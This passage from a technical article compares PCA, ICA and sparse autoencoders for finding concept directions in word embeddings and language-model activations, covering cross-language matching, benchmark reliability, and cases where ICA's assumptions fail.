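The shared shift μ has become a source of variance. The first component will point along μ if its squared length is larger than the variance from any other difference within the pairs. Suppose μ has length 2, and the paired texts also differ in word count, which is represented along a perpendicular direction. If the variance of the differences along that direction is 1, PCA finds the concept, because 4 is greater than 1. If the variance is 9, PCA finds word count instead, even though averaging a hundred differences would give a direction only about 9 degrees from μ.

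PCA's one clear advantage over the average is that it doesn't require labelling which text in each pair is the positive example. Without labels, it can't determine the sign of the direction. *EasySteer* sets the sign afterwards by checking which set of examples has the higher average score.

For labelled pairs, the average difference is usually a better choice than the first principal component of the differences. Im and Li compared the methods on Llama-7B-Chat, using two-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and accepting correction. On average, the model gave the intended answer 75% of the time when steered with the average difference and 53% of the time when steered with the principal component. When they plotted the activations for accepting correction, the positive and negative examples separated along a line nearly perpendicular to the PCA direction.

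Those results concern PCA as Im and Li define it, which finds variance among the differences and so discards the shift they have in common. Im and Li also prove that the average difference is the single vector that, when added to the negative activations, brings them closest to their positive partners in mean squared distance. This is a general property of averages and doesn't guarantee the best change in behaviour.

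### Concepts in low-variance directions

An analyst who uses PCA on ordinary activations usually keeps the components with the most variance and discards the rest. This risks losing important concepts too, because the linear model doesn't require them to vary a lot.

In some models, a direction's variance is a very poor guide to its importance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that after the third block of GPT-2, two of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance in the residual stream. Keeping only those two ruined the model's predictions. In Mistral, a larger model, the paper compared the 128 leading principal components at one layer with the 128 directions that best predicted a later layer. The two sets overlapped by 4%, and random subspaces of this size in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%, so high variance was almost no help in identifying the directions that mattered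 later.

The paper's explanation is less convincing. It defines importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity, reports that sensitivity is about the same in every direction, and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is uniform, importance should be just as concentrated as variance.

*Concepts Whisper* provides more direct evidence about concepts. It found that concept directions among the activations tend to avoid a model's dominant dimensions, which here are the highest-variance principal axes of the token vectors, not of the activations. Random directions also leaned towards the low-variance axes, but concept directions did so more than matched random directions in 13 of the 17 models. Sparse autoencoder features and linear probe weights leaned the same way, so the tendency doesn't come only from subtracting one activation from another.

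The paper also tested steering along different parts of a concept's direction. In four of five models, steering along the part in high-variance axes worsened the prediction of ordinary text more than steering along the part in low-variance axes. In Gemma-2-2B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 4.8% for the high-variance part and 1.8% for the low-variance part. All the concepts came from word pairs. A direction with low variance among token vectors can still have high variance among activations, so PCA on activations could find some of the concepts that have low variance among token vectors.

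A concept's share of the variance can also change from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared two directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that separate true statements from false ones. One tracks truth in all statements, and the other reverses when a statement contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. Their shares were equal at layer 12, and the general direction's was larger by the middle layers. An analyst who chose the direction with the most variance at layer 7 would have picked one that reverses true and false for negated statements.

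Some concepts can be detected using only the high-variance dimensions. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) trained probes to recognise rhetorical questions, using the difference between average activations. Keeping only the first 64 principal components barely changed the probes' performance. This supports using PCA to reduce the number of dimensions, but it doesn't show that any single component represents the concept. In the example with two concepts, keeping both principal components preserves all the information even though each component mixes the two concepts.

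Analysts often use PCA to reduce the number of dimensions before searching for the ICA rotation. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend discarding directions with very little variance, which often reduces noise and can prevent the algorithm from fitting chance patterns in the sample. However, ICA can't recover a concept that lay mainly in the discarded directions. If the analyst keeps every dimension, whitening scales up the low-variance ones to match the variance of the rest, which amplifies any noise in them as much as the concepts.

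## Tests of both methods on word embeddings

Researchers first compared ICA with PCA on language using word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. These models are much simpler than today's language models, which compute a new vector each time a word appears. This makes the comparison easy to follow, because an analyst can run both methods on a whole vocabulary and see which words score highest on each axis.

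### Early work on English

In *WordICA*, Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) counted how often each of 1,000 common words came just before or just after each of 10,000 words in a collection of e-books. They reduced the counts to a few dozen dimensions with singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA, and used ICA to rotate the result. They then compared the SVD axes and the ICA axes with 58 grammatical categories that linguists had assigned by hand. The ICA axes separated the categories better at every number of dimensions they tried. Rotation adds no information, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of axes.

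*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test* (Musil and Mareček, 2024) tests whether people can interpret the axes. In a word-intruder test, a reader sees four words from one end of an axis and a fifth from a different axis, and has to pick the odd one out. Musil and Mareček tested both ends of 512 axes for vectors trained mostly on news text. Three people found the intruder in 42% of the tests for ICA axes and 31% for the original coordinates, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

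They then automated the test with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and added PCA to the comparison. The model tended to pick words in certain positions in the list, so they asked each question five times with the words in different positions and required three correct answers. GPT-3.5 passed 46% of the tests for ICA, 28% for the original coordinates and 27% for PCA. Independent random guesses would pass about 6%, so the PCA axes had some meaning, but the ICA axes were much clearer.

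A score near 50% may be close to the maximum, because most ICA axes had a clear meaning at only one end. Musil and Mareček also combined axes by multiplying a word's values on them. In vectors trained on fiction, the words with the highest products for a sound axis and an animal axis included "growl", "barking" and "purr".

### Words as combinations of a few axes

Yamagiwa and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors on 17 million words of English and labelled each ICA axis with its highest-scoring word. "Ferrari" had large values on the axes for "cars" and "italian", "kurosawa" on those for "film" and "japanese", and "sushi" on those for "japanese" and "dishes". They found such examples by searching for words with high values on two axes, so these don't show how well a typical word fits the pattern.

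A version of the intruder test uses distances between word embeddings instead of human readers. It takes the five top words on an axis and adds an intruder, a word that ranks in the bottom half on that axis but in the top tenth on another. The score is the average distance from the intruder to the five words, divided by the average distance among the five. A score of 1 means the intruder is, on average, as far from the five words as they are from one another.

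In another test, Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the ten largest coordinates of each vector and set the other 290 to zero. They then measured how often the answer to a word analogy was among the ten nearest words, and how well similarities between vectors matched human ratings.

| Axes of the whitened vectors | Intruder score | Analogies solved with ten coordinates | Correlation with human ratings with ten coordinates |
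|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 1.57 | 37% | 0.36 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 18% | 0.27 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 13% | 0.20 |
| ZCA | 1.04 | 10% | 0.17 |

ZCA whitens the vectors while moving them as little as possible. Varimax, an older statistical method, rotates the axes so that each word has a few large coordinates and many small ones. With all 300 coordinates, the four methods all score 54% and 0.45, because rotation doesn't change distances or angles. The intruder scores therefore differ only because the axes have different top words.

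The gap between varimax and ICA is relevant to whether concept directions can be identified. Varimax looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as uneven as possible. Because a rotation preserves the length of every vector, this amounts to maximising the sum of the coordinates' fourth powers, which for whitened data is the same as maximising the total kurtosis of the axes. Varimax is therefore almost exactly a version of ICA that uses kurtosis, while Yamagiwa and colleagues used a measure less sensitive to outliers. If the words were mixtures of independent concepts, both measures should lead to the same axes, given enough data and a successful search. They did not, since varimax scored 1.26 and ICA scored 1.57. Part of the gap may come from the search, because stopping ICA after 100 rounds lowered its score to 1.42.

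### Seven languages analysed separately

Yamagiwa and colleagues next used published fastText vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. Each language had its own 300-dimensional vectors, trained on text in that language. The researchers fitted ICA and PCA separately for each language, using the vectors for 50,000 words.

They matched the axes only afterwards, using dictionary translations of about 5,000 English words. They correlated every English axis with every axis of the other language and paired them off, starting with the highest correlation. The ICA axes matched well, while the PCA axes matched poorly. The five best ICA matches concerned first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals.

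The ICA axes were also far from Gaussian, as the theory requires. Their median excess kurtosis ranged from about 12 in Chinese to 30 in English. An on–off concept would have these values if it were active in about 6% and 3% of words, respectively. With 50,000 words and 300 dimensions, ICA is unlikely to have found non-Gaussian axes by chance, as it can in small samples.

If the axes correspond across languages, matching them should help with translation. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by matching the axes and then finding the nearest word in Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian to each of 1,500 English test words. For comparison, they used a dictionary to learn either the best linear map between two languages (least squares) or the best rotation (Procrustes). They ran the test on the fastText vectors and on MUSE, a second collection whose vectors were already aligned across languages.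 They then repeated it after multiplying each language's vectors by a different random matrix, which rotated and stretched the space.

| Correct translations | fastText | fastText, distorted | MUSE | MUSE, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.72% | 55.28% | 78.91% | 51.44% |
| Procrustes | 84.95% | 18.72% | 78.41% | 20.19% |
| ICA | 19.48% | 18.60% | 43.27% | 43.31% |
| PCA | 0.92% | 0.64% | 2.13% | 0.40% |

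ICA did much worse than the supervised methods on the original vectors, but it also had much less freedom to fit the dictionary. The supervised methods used the dictionary to fit a rotation, which has 44,850 adjustable angles in 300 dimensions, whereas ICA used it only to pair axes. PCA used the dictionary in the same way as ICA and translated almost nothing correctly.

The random distortion matters because training doesn't fix the coordinates of word embeddings or language models. If a method's axes depend on the coordinates, two analysts could disagree just because they used different coordinates. As the theory predicts, the distortion barely affected ICA, changing its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Procrustes lost most of its accuracy because it relied on the languages' embeddings having similar shapes in their original coordinates.

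This stability doesn't show that the axes are concepts. Whatever the data, ICA finds the same axes regardless of the coordinates used, even if the data are not mixtures of independent variables.

### BERT and image models

Yamagiwa and colleagues also analysed BERT, an early transformer that computes a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. They fitted ICA to 100,000 tokens and matched 300 of BERT's 768 axes with those of the English fastText vectors. Both models had an axis for ships and the sea. On BERT's axis, "shore" had a large value when it meant the coast but one near zero in "shore up". The PCA axes again matched poorly.

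For images, they ran 100,000 photographs from 1,000 categories through five image models. They used the photographs to match axes between these models, and the category names to match image axes with word axes. One image axis had high values for pictures of bottles and beer, and the corresponding fastText axis had high values for "beer", "bottle" and "wine". Two of the image models, ResMLP and Swin Transformer, agreed well with the word vectors. The reference image model did too, but that could be because it had learned to match pictures with text. The evidence for BERT and the image models consists of correlations and heat maps of selected items, with no equivalent of the translation test.

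### What agreement across languages proves

ICA finds some of the same axes in word embeddings of different languages, while PCA finds very few shared axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that the ICA axes are nearly universal. A simpler explanation for much of the agreement is that the training texts share topics, since people write about ships, plants and meals in every language.

The translation results fit this explanation. ICA was more than twice as accurate on MUSE as on fastText, which Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute to MUSE's prior alignment. However, ICA's accuracy stayed at 43% even after the random distortion destroyed that alignment. A more likely reason is that the MUSE vectors come from Wikipedia, which covers many of the same subjects in each language, while the fastText vectors also come from general web pages.

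Using translation pairs is a smaller problem, since the test of PCA used them too and the test words were separate from those used for matching. But the procedure matches every axis to one in the other language, even if that language has no equivalent, so a list of matched axes doesn't show how many are shared.

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, first tested statistically whether the same axes reappear when ICA runs again on the same data from a new random start. They ran ICA ten times each on English, Japanese and Chinese fastText vectors and grouped the results into 300 clusters per language. A cluster counted as stable if its members were much more similar to one another than to other components. Only 118 English, 104 Chinese and 64 Japanese clusters were stable. Most of the axes from a single run may therefore depend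 on the random start, a problem ICA shares with sparse autoencoders.

Li and colleagues then took the 118 most stable axes from each language and tested which were related across languages, with error rates set at 1%. They found 47 groups, 26 of which included all three languages. These covered subjects such as religion, film, mathematics and the army. Some matches were loose, such as an English axis for "boat", "sail" and "buoy" grouped with a Japanese one for the fishing industry, fishermen and whaling. The tests may have missed some shared axes, but they found only 26 of a possible 300 in all three languages, which is far from a universal set.

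Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar. They agreed with one another 70% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance. This statistic measures only agreement among the judges, although Li and colleagues interpret it as fair agreement between the axes and human judgement. Li and colleagues also tried BERT, using a small collection of translated talks, but ICA did not converge. They attribute this mainly to too little data.

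### Newer embedding models

Later studies have used ICA for narrower questions. *SCDTour* (2025) uses it to study how words change meaning, with "graft" as an example. Among the 200 axes it starts from, the top words on one relevant axis were about plants, and those on another were about medicine. After PCA reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions, the top words on the relevant axes had no obvious connection. With only five dimensions, no method gave coherent axes.

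In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ICA could isolate language in 25 modern embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They fitted 32 components to English sentences and their translations together, then subtracted one sentence's component values from the other's in each pair. If language has its own direction and the translations otherwise match, most of the difference should fall on one component. This happened in the stronger models. Models that concentrated more of the difference on one component also tended to score higher at matching translations, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 for ten languages paired with English.

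The correlation is weaker evidence about the language direction than it seems. The difference between a sentence and its translation can be concentrated only if the two have similar values on all the other components, which is close to what the benchmark measures. When Myntti and colleagues paired English sentences with the wrong Greek ones, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.22, although the overall difference between the two languages was unchanged.

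The language component was fairly stable. Across eight random starts, ICA gave consistent results for all ten languages in two of the four models tested, and for nine and seven languages in the other two. Finding it was easier than recovering 300 axes, because half the sentences were in each language, which makes language a large and very non-Gaussian source of variation. PCA might have found it too, but the study did not compare the two methods. With many more than 32 components, ICA showed no clear language component or failed to converge, perhaps because the datasets were small and uniform.

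*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compares several methods on vectors that represent satellite images. The median PCA component responded to 9 of 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland, compared with 12 for the median original coordinate. In one sparse autoencoder, 88% of features responded to at most one group, but so did 89% of features in a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary directions were random and untrained. A feature that is zero for nearly every image can't respond to many groups, whatever its direction. ICA also favours axes on which a few items have large values, so its axes need a similar control before their selectivity can count as evidence of learned concepts.

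## Tests of both methods on language model activations

ICA is harder to fit to a language model's activations than to word embeddings, partly because a few activations are far longer than the rest. In a 2023 study of a small model, ICA appeared weaker than sparse autoencoders. In June 2026, Liu and Han reported much better results after changing how the algorithm runs.

### ICA and PCA as baselines in 2023

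In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers and 512 dimensions. They compared SAE features with principal components, independent components, random directions and the model's own coordinates, using 150 directions of each kind.

GPT-4 interpreted each direction by reading five passages on which the direction had high values and writing a description, such as "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's value at each token of ten other passages, half chosen for high values and half at random. A direction's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The first five SAE features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so the descriptions fitted some features much better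 than others.

SAE features had the highest average scores, with a wide lead in the early layers. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE was barely ahead. ICA was the best of the four alternatives to SAEs, so the results favour it over PCA but not over SAEs.

The team used much less data for ICA than for the SAEs because it could not find a working version of ICA that ran on graphics processors. In a comment on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, an online summary of the work, a team member estimated that the SAEs had 10 to 50 times as much data. The team member added that more data might have improved ICA's scores, but that ICA still could not have found more components than dimensions.

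The team's earlier tests may have unfairly favored PCA. *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* describes a trial on the 2,048 neurons of an MLP layer, in which the team scored the first directions from each method. For PCA, these are the directions that capture the most variance. About the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable, but the later ones were no more interpretable than single neurons. On average, neither PCA nor ICA beat single neurons.

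The scoring method is also unreliable. A direction may have high values throughout a passage full of numbers. The description "numeric values" then scores well because it separates that passage from random ones, even if it doesn't predict how the direction's values differ between tokens within the passage. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores don't distinguish a trained model from a random one.

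Cunningham and colleagues also compared SAE features with principal components, though not independent components, by editing activations in the larger Pythia-410M. The model had to complete sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The researchers replaced "Bob" with another name, ran the model again, and copied feature values from this second run into the original one. Copying a few SAE features brought the output closer to that of the second run than copying the same number of principal components did. With enough components, PCA could match the second run's output exactly, because a full set of principal components reconstructs every activation without error, while an SAE's reconstruction always has some error.

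Among SAE features, interpretability was weakly correlated with kurtosis (0.24 in the paper's text, 0.15 in its table) and almost uncorrelated with variance (0.02), which also suggested that ICA was worth reconsidering.

### Getting FastICA to converge

Liu and Han think that researchers have underestimated ICA because standard software works poorly on language model activations. They fitted ICA separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million residual-stream activations per layer. SAEs need far more data. Each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

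Their first change was to scale every activation to length one before whitening, so that a few very long activations can't dominate the fit. These outliers cause problems for other methods too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separately measures how well SAEs reconstruct the part of an activation outside the first principal component.

The second change loosened the convergence test. FastICA normally requires every component to settle, so a few slow ones among hundreds can cause the whole layer to fail. Liu and Han also accept a layer if 95% of its components have settled, and flag the rest as unstable.

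| GPT-2 layers accepted, out of 12 | Original activations | Activations scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
| Every component must settle | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of components are enough | 6 | 10 |

The third change deals with layers that still fail. The software starts with as many components as dimensions and halves the number until the fit passes, down to a minimum of 16. Many layers passed at full size. In the layers that did not, the fit may miss concepts that lie mainly in low-variance directions.

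Scaling the activations also means that Comon's theorem no longer guarantees that ICA can identify the concept directions. The theorem assumes that the concepts' strengths are independent, but scaling turns an activation As into As/‖As‖, which divides every concept's strength by ‖As‖. When one concept is very strong, the others shrink, so the scaled strengths are not exactly independent even if the original ones were.

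The search can converge without finding real structure in the data. With only 1,000 scaled activations, nine GPT-2 layers passed the strict test, and eight passed with a million. But even 1,000 points of pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions contain directions with an excess kurtosis of nearly 600, because an axis that points at one whitened data point gives that point a huge value and all the others small ones.

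Convergence also does not show that another run would find the same components. Testing that requires several random starts. Li and colleagues did this with word embeddings and found that fewer than half of the components were stable.

### How much the kurtosis proves

Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of random directions, the dictionary directions of public SAEs, and ICA components. In all three models, the random directions were close to Gaussian, the SAE directions were further from Gaussian, and the ICA components were the furthest. The ICA components they later sampled for labelling had a median excess kurtosis of about 24 in GPT-2, 17 in Gemma and 22 in Qwen. An on–off concept has an excess kurtosis of 22 if it is active in about 4% of tokens.

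ICA was almost certain to beat random directions, because it searches for non-Gaussian directions and a random direction mixes many components. The comparison therefore shows that the algorithm worked on non-Gaussian data, but it does not show that the components are concepts.

Most of the high values are still unlikely to be due to chance. In a million points of Gaussian noise, an axis through a single point has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.6 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and about 5 in Gemma's 2,304.

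The comparison with SAEs is not entirely fair, because Liu and Han measured activations along ICA's reading directions but along the SAEs' dictionary directions, which are writing directions. Measurements along writing directions can include contributions from other features, which tends to make the values more Gaussian. The values from an SAE's own encoder, which are mostly zero, could have much higher kurtosis.

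### Can people label the components?

A component could be far from Gaussian and still mean nothing to a person, so Liu and Han had expert annotators examine 50 randomly chosen converged components from each model. An annotator read passages with high scores for a component and proposed a label. The annotator then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not, and revised the label if the component responded to the wrong sentences.

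| Confidence in the label | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3.5 2B Base | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 44 | 43 | 40 | 127 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Unclear | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 142 received a label. One GPT-2 component, labeled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on a sentence about a "jungler" fighting a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

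A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new test sentences and rated the support for each from 0 to 10. The expert judged 121 labels supported and the other 6 partly supported, and rated 112 labels 8 or higher. This confirms that the labels make correct predictions on new sentences, but it doesn't show that two people would independently choose the same label, because the second expert saw the original labels before writing the tests.

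The main weakness is that Liu and Han did not label any principal components, random directions or SAE features for comparison. An expert who can read many passages and revise a label several times might find a workable description for some of those too. ICA did much better than PCA in Musil and Mareček's word-intruder tests, but those tests used word embeddings.

The published labels do allow a rough check. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, which makes them the most similar to random directions. Six of the ten were unclear, three had low-confidence labels and only one had a high-confidence label. Of the other 140, 126 had high-confidence labels. So the annotators did not find a convincing meaning in every component. But their software displayed each component's kurtosis, which may have influenced their confidence, and ten components are too few to replace a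 proper control.

### Words, phrases and wider context

Most of the labels are narrow. Annotators classed 98 of the 150 components as responding to a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as a first letter. The most non-Gaussian component in the GPT-2 sample, with an excess kurtosis of 298, responds to the word "after". Changing "after" to "when" in a test sentence reduced the absolute value of its score from 22.4 to 1.0.

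A component with an abstract label can turn out to respond to something narrow. The second expert changed "scientific research, citation" to "scientific reference-title final period" for a component that responds to the full stop at the end of a paper's title in a list of references.

Liu and Han measured how much context a component needs by deleting the beginning of a text. They looked for the shortest remaining text, up to 11 tokens, in which the component kept its sign and was among the 15 strongest at the final token. In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Components that needed the most context were often most common in the middle layers.

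This may explain why components with higher kurtosis tend to be easier to interpret. If a component responds to one word, the pattern is easy to see from a few examples, whereas a component that depends on an earlier paragraph is harder to describe. The same tendency could make it harder to find a concept such as deception, which usually depends on a whole conversation. But ICA can find components that need wide context. One in Gemma, with an excess kurtosis of 9.8, responds when a text refers back to one of two alternatives it has just introduced.

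A paragraph that uses the word "bank" four times shows how components combine. Before the first layer, all four occurrences have the same components, because the model looks up the same vector for each. In GPT-2's later layers, the components differ. At "Maya stopped at the bank", the strongest include ones for investment and departments. At "sitting on the grassy bank", they include ones for sitting, body movement and open areas. None of the strongest components stands specifically for a riverbank.

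The last "bank" is in the phrase "then a bank of earth holding the river in place". A reader would call this a riverbank, but the investment component is still among the strongest in GPT-2's activation there. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activation at "bank" cannot reflect the words that follow, and the words just before it were about counters, accounts and vaults. An analyst who labelled each "bank" by its meaning in the finished sentence would wrongly count this as an error by ICA.

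The components of static token vectors also show how the words in a counterfactual pair differ. In Qwen, "king" and "queen" share a component for royalty. "Queen" also has a strong component for women and one for the letter Q, while "king" has one for the letter K but none for men among its top five. Similarly, a component for women is prominent in "actress" but not in "actor". So the difference vector between "king" and "queen" contains spelling as well as gender, and gender may be represented by a female component that is present or absent rather than by a balanced scale from male to female. These are a few chosen examples, however, and "father" does have a strong component for men.

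### Predicting and removing a topic

SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, offers a way to evaluate components without human labels. Liu and Han used two of its tests, on two layers of each model. The first, sparse probing, measures how well a few components can predict a known property of a text. For news articles about world affairs, it works like this:

1. Run the model on articles about world affairs and on other articles, and average each component's values over each article.
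2. Choose the k components whose averages differ most between the two groups.
3. Train a linear probe that uses only those k values, and test it on new articles.

SAE features can't be negative, so Liu and Han split each ICA or PCA component into a positive and a negative side and made each side a separate candidate feature for the probe.

ICA predicted about as well as the public SAEs and better than PCA in all three models. It also beat ITDA, a method that uses less compute to build a dictionary from activations. In one Gemma layer, ICA also beat SAEs with smaller dictionaries, so having fewer directions to choose from does not alone explain its good results.

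As with word embeddings, the full set of independent components contains the same information as the full set of principal components, so ICA must have put more of the relevant information into a few components. We would expect this if principal components blend concepts. But it does not prove that ICA has found the right directions, because a component can predict world news well while also responding to other things.

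Other benchmarks suggest that PCA is a poor way to find concepts. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most methods, including SAEs, at detecting concepts and at steering, although it beat SAEs in some tests of where a model encodes a concept.

The second test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing a few components erases one topic without affecting the others. It trains a separate probe for each topic. It then finds the N components most closely associated with one topic, sets them to zero and rebuilds the activation. The score is high if the probe for that topic gets much worse while the probes for other topics barely change.

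Liu and Han ran this test on ICA and SAEs but not on PCA. ICA scored higher when they removed a small or moderate number of components, but with larger numbers the SAEs caught up and sometimes did better. On their project page, they explain that 500 directions are a much larger share of ICA's smaller set than of an SAE's dictionary. In a GPT-2 layer with all 768 components, each with a positive and a negative side, 500 is about a third of the 1,536 directions.

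ICA's early lead could also be due to its smaller number of components. A large SAE may split one topic across dozens of narrow features, so removing five of them has little effect, while ICA has to represent the same topic with fewer components. Separating the effect of size from the effect of choosing non-Gaussian directions would require testing small SAEs or other sets of 768 directions.

### How reliable are these benchmarks?

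*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises against using targeted probe perturbation at all. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as a real difference.

| Test on one Gemma 2 2B SAE | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
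| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With 50 features, the perturbation score would have to nearly double to count as a reliable improvement. Averaging over layers and datasets, as Liu and Han did, reduces this noise, but it can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Chanin found that when the test removed 50 or more features, every SAE's score fell as it trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

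Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained SAEs on them to check how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. When the test removed ten features, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with this match. With 500 features the correlation was 0.60. It was 0.71 when the test used features that the SAEs were too small to have learned, although a good test should show no correlation in that case.

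Sparse probing did better, with a correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with the true match for features and combinations of features that the SAEs could have learned. But with 16 features, the test became too easy. Nearly every trained SAE identified a single true feature with over 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore get a nearly perfect probing score when its directions are 40 or 50 degrees off.

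Chanin tested only SAEs, so these figures may not carry over to ICA. Liu and Han acknowledge the criticism and warn against interpreting their perturbation results in isolation. Their sparse probing results are stronger evidence and, unlike the perturbation results, include PCA. They still need a control with random directions, because in work by Korznikov and colleagues, which Chanin cites, SAEs with random features matched trained ones on sparse probing, automated interpretation and causal editing.

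In a November 2026 review of the field, Barez and colleagues accept that ICA can perform about as well as SAEs. They leave open whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or a method with a lot of room for improvement.

### Partial agreement with sparse autoencoders

If ICA and SAEs recover the same underlying concepts, their writing directions should match. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the public SAE feature in the same layer whose dictionary direction had the largest absolute cosine with it. Most components had a moderate match, and this was true at every depth. They illustrate the range with the lowest, median and highest matches among the components that the annotators had labelled:

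| Absolute cosine with the nearest SAE feature | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

A search through thousands of features will find one fairly close to a given direction by chance. If the directions were random, the best match among about 30,000 features in GPT-2 would typically have a cosine of 0.15, and the best among 16,000 in Gemma about 0.09. The lowest matches are no better than this, while the median is three to five times the chance level. Repeating the search with randomly rotated axes of the whitened data would show how much of the excess over chance comes from shared high-variance dimensions.

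A cosine of 0.44 means an angle of 64 degrees, so most components are not copies of SAE features. But a component and its nearest feature can respond to the same text. The GPT-2 component for "after" has a cosine of 0.44 with its nearest feature, which was the most active SAE feature on the component's top example. In Liu and Han's nine examples, the nearest feature was active for all six medium and high matches and inactive for all three low ones.

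SAE features and ICA components also differ in how their values change along a sentence. In a sentence about depositing a check, SAE features mostly peaked at a single token or a short span, while one ICA component for finance stayed active near "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". SAE training favors using few features at each token, which may explain the difference.

If both methods find the same direction, that is some evidence that the direction reflects the model rather than the algorithm. The evidence is weaker because both methods favour directions along which most values are near zero and a few are large, so both could pick out the same rare words or odd formatting.

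A close match also helps check labels. One Gemma component that annotators labelled "female-centered narrative" has a cosine of 0.73 with an SAE feature whose public label is about encouragement. Liu and Han tested that feature on a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese, and its value was 99.5. Changing the woman to a man reduced it to 77, and then changing his interests to cars, football and video games reduced it to 41. The feature seems to have more to do with gender than with encouragement, but changing the interests had a larger effect than changing the person's sex.

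## Where the assumptions of independent component analysis fail

Comon's theorem guarantees that ICA finds the concept directions when the concepts' strengths are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the space has exactly one dimension per concept. Language probably violates all three conditions to some extent. ICA may then have no basis for choosing among axes, so two analysts can get different ones. It may also give both analysts the same wrong axes, which is harder to notice.

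### Two concepts that always occur together

French nouns have both a gender and a number, while conjunctions have neither. Suppose a model encodes feminine versus masculine along one direction and plural versus singular along a perpendicular one. Nouns make up 10% of tokens, and the four combinations of gender and number are equally common among them. At a noun, the strength along each direction is +√10 or −√10, and the two signs are independent. At every other token, both strengths are zero.

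The strengths are uncorrelated, because feminine nouns are plural as often as masculine ones, but they are not independent, since one is zero exactly when the other is. Each has a variance of one and an excess kurtosis of 7, like the independent concepts in the earlier example. As before, let y₊ and y₋ be their sum and difference divided by √2.

In 5% of tokens the signs agree, so y₊ is ±√20 and y₋ is zero. In another 5% they disagree, and the values are the other way round. The average of y₊⁴ is therefore 0.05 × 400 = 20, which gives an excess kurtosis of 17. Along a direction at angle t from the gender direction,

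kurt(y) = 7 + 10 sin²(2t).

The magnitude of excess kurtosis is lowest along the directions for the two real concepts, gender and number, and highest halfway between them. ICA based on kurtosis maximizes this magnitude, so it returns one axis for "feminine plural versus masculine singular" and another for "feminine singular versus masculine plural". Even if the cubic version of FastICA starts one degree from the gender direction, it moves to 4, 14 and then 39 degrees away, and settles at 45.

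ICA looks for the most independent coordinates, and here the mixtures are more independent than the concepts. The mutual information between the two mixtures is only 0.004 bits, compared with 0.47 bits between gender and number. A better measure of non-Gaussianity would therefore not help.

The problem can arise even when the two concepts coincide only some of the time. If they are equally common and their signs are independent, the mixtures have higher kurtosis than the concepts once more than a third of one concept's occurrences coincide with the other's. An analyst who suspects it can add text in which the concepts occur separately. The French article "les", for example, is plural but doesn't show gender. But the analyst has to know which concepts to separate, and ICA is appealing because it doesn't need a list of concepts.

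### Dependence left between components

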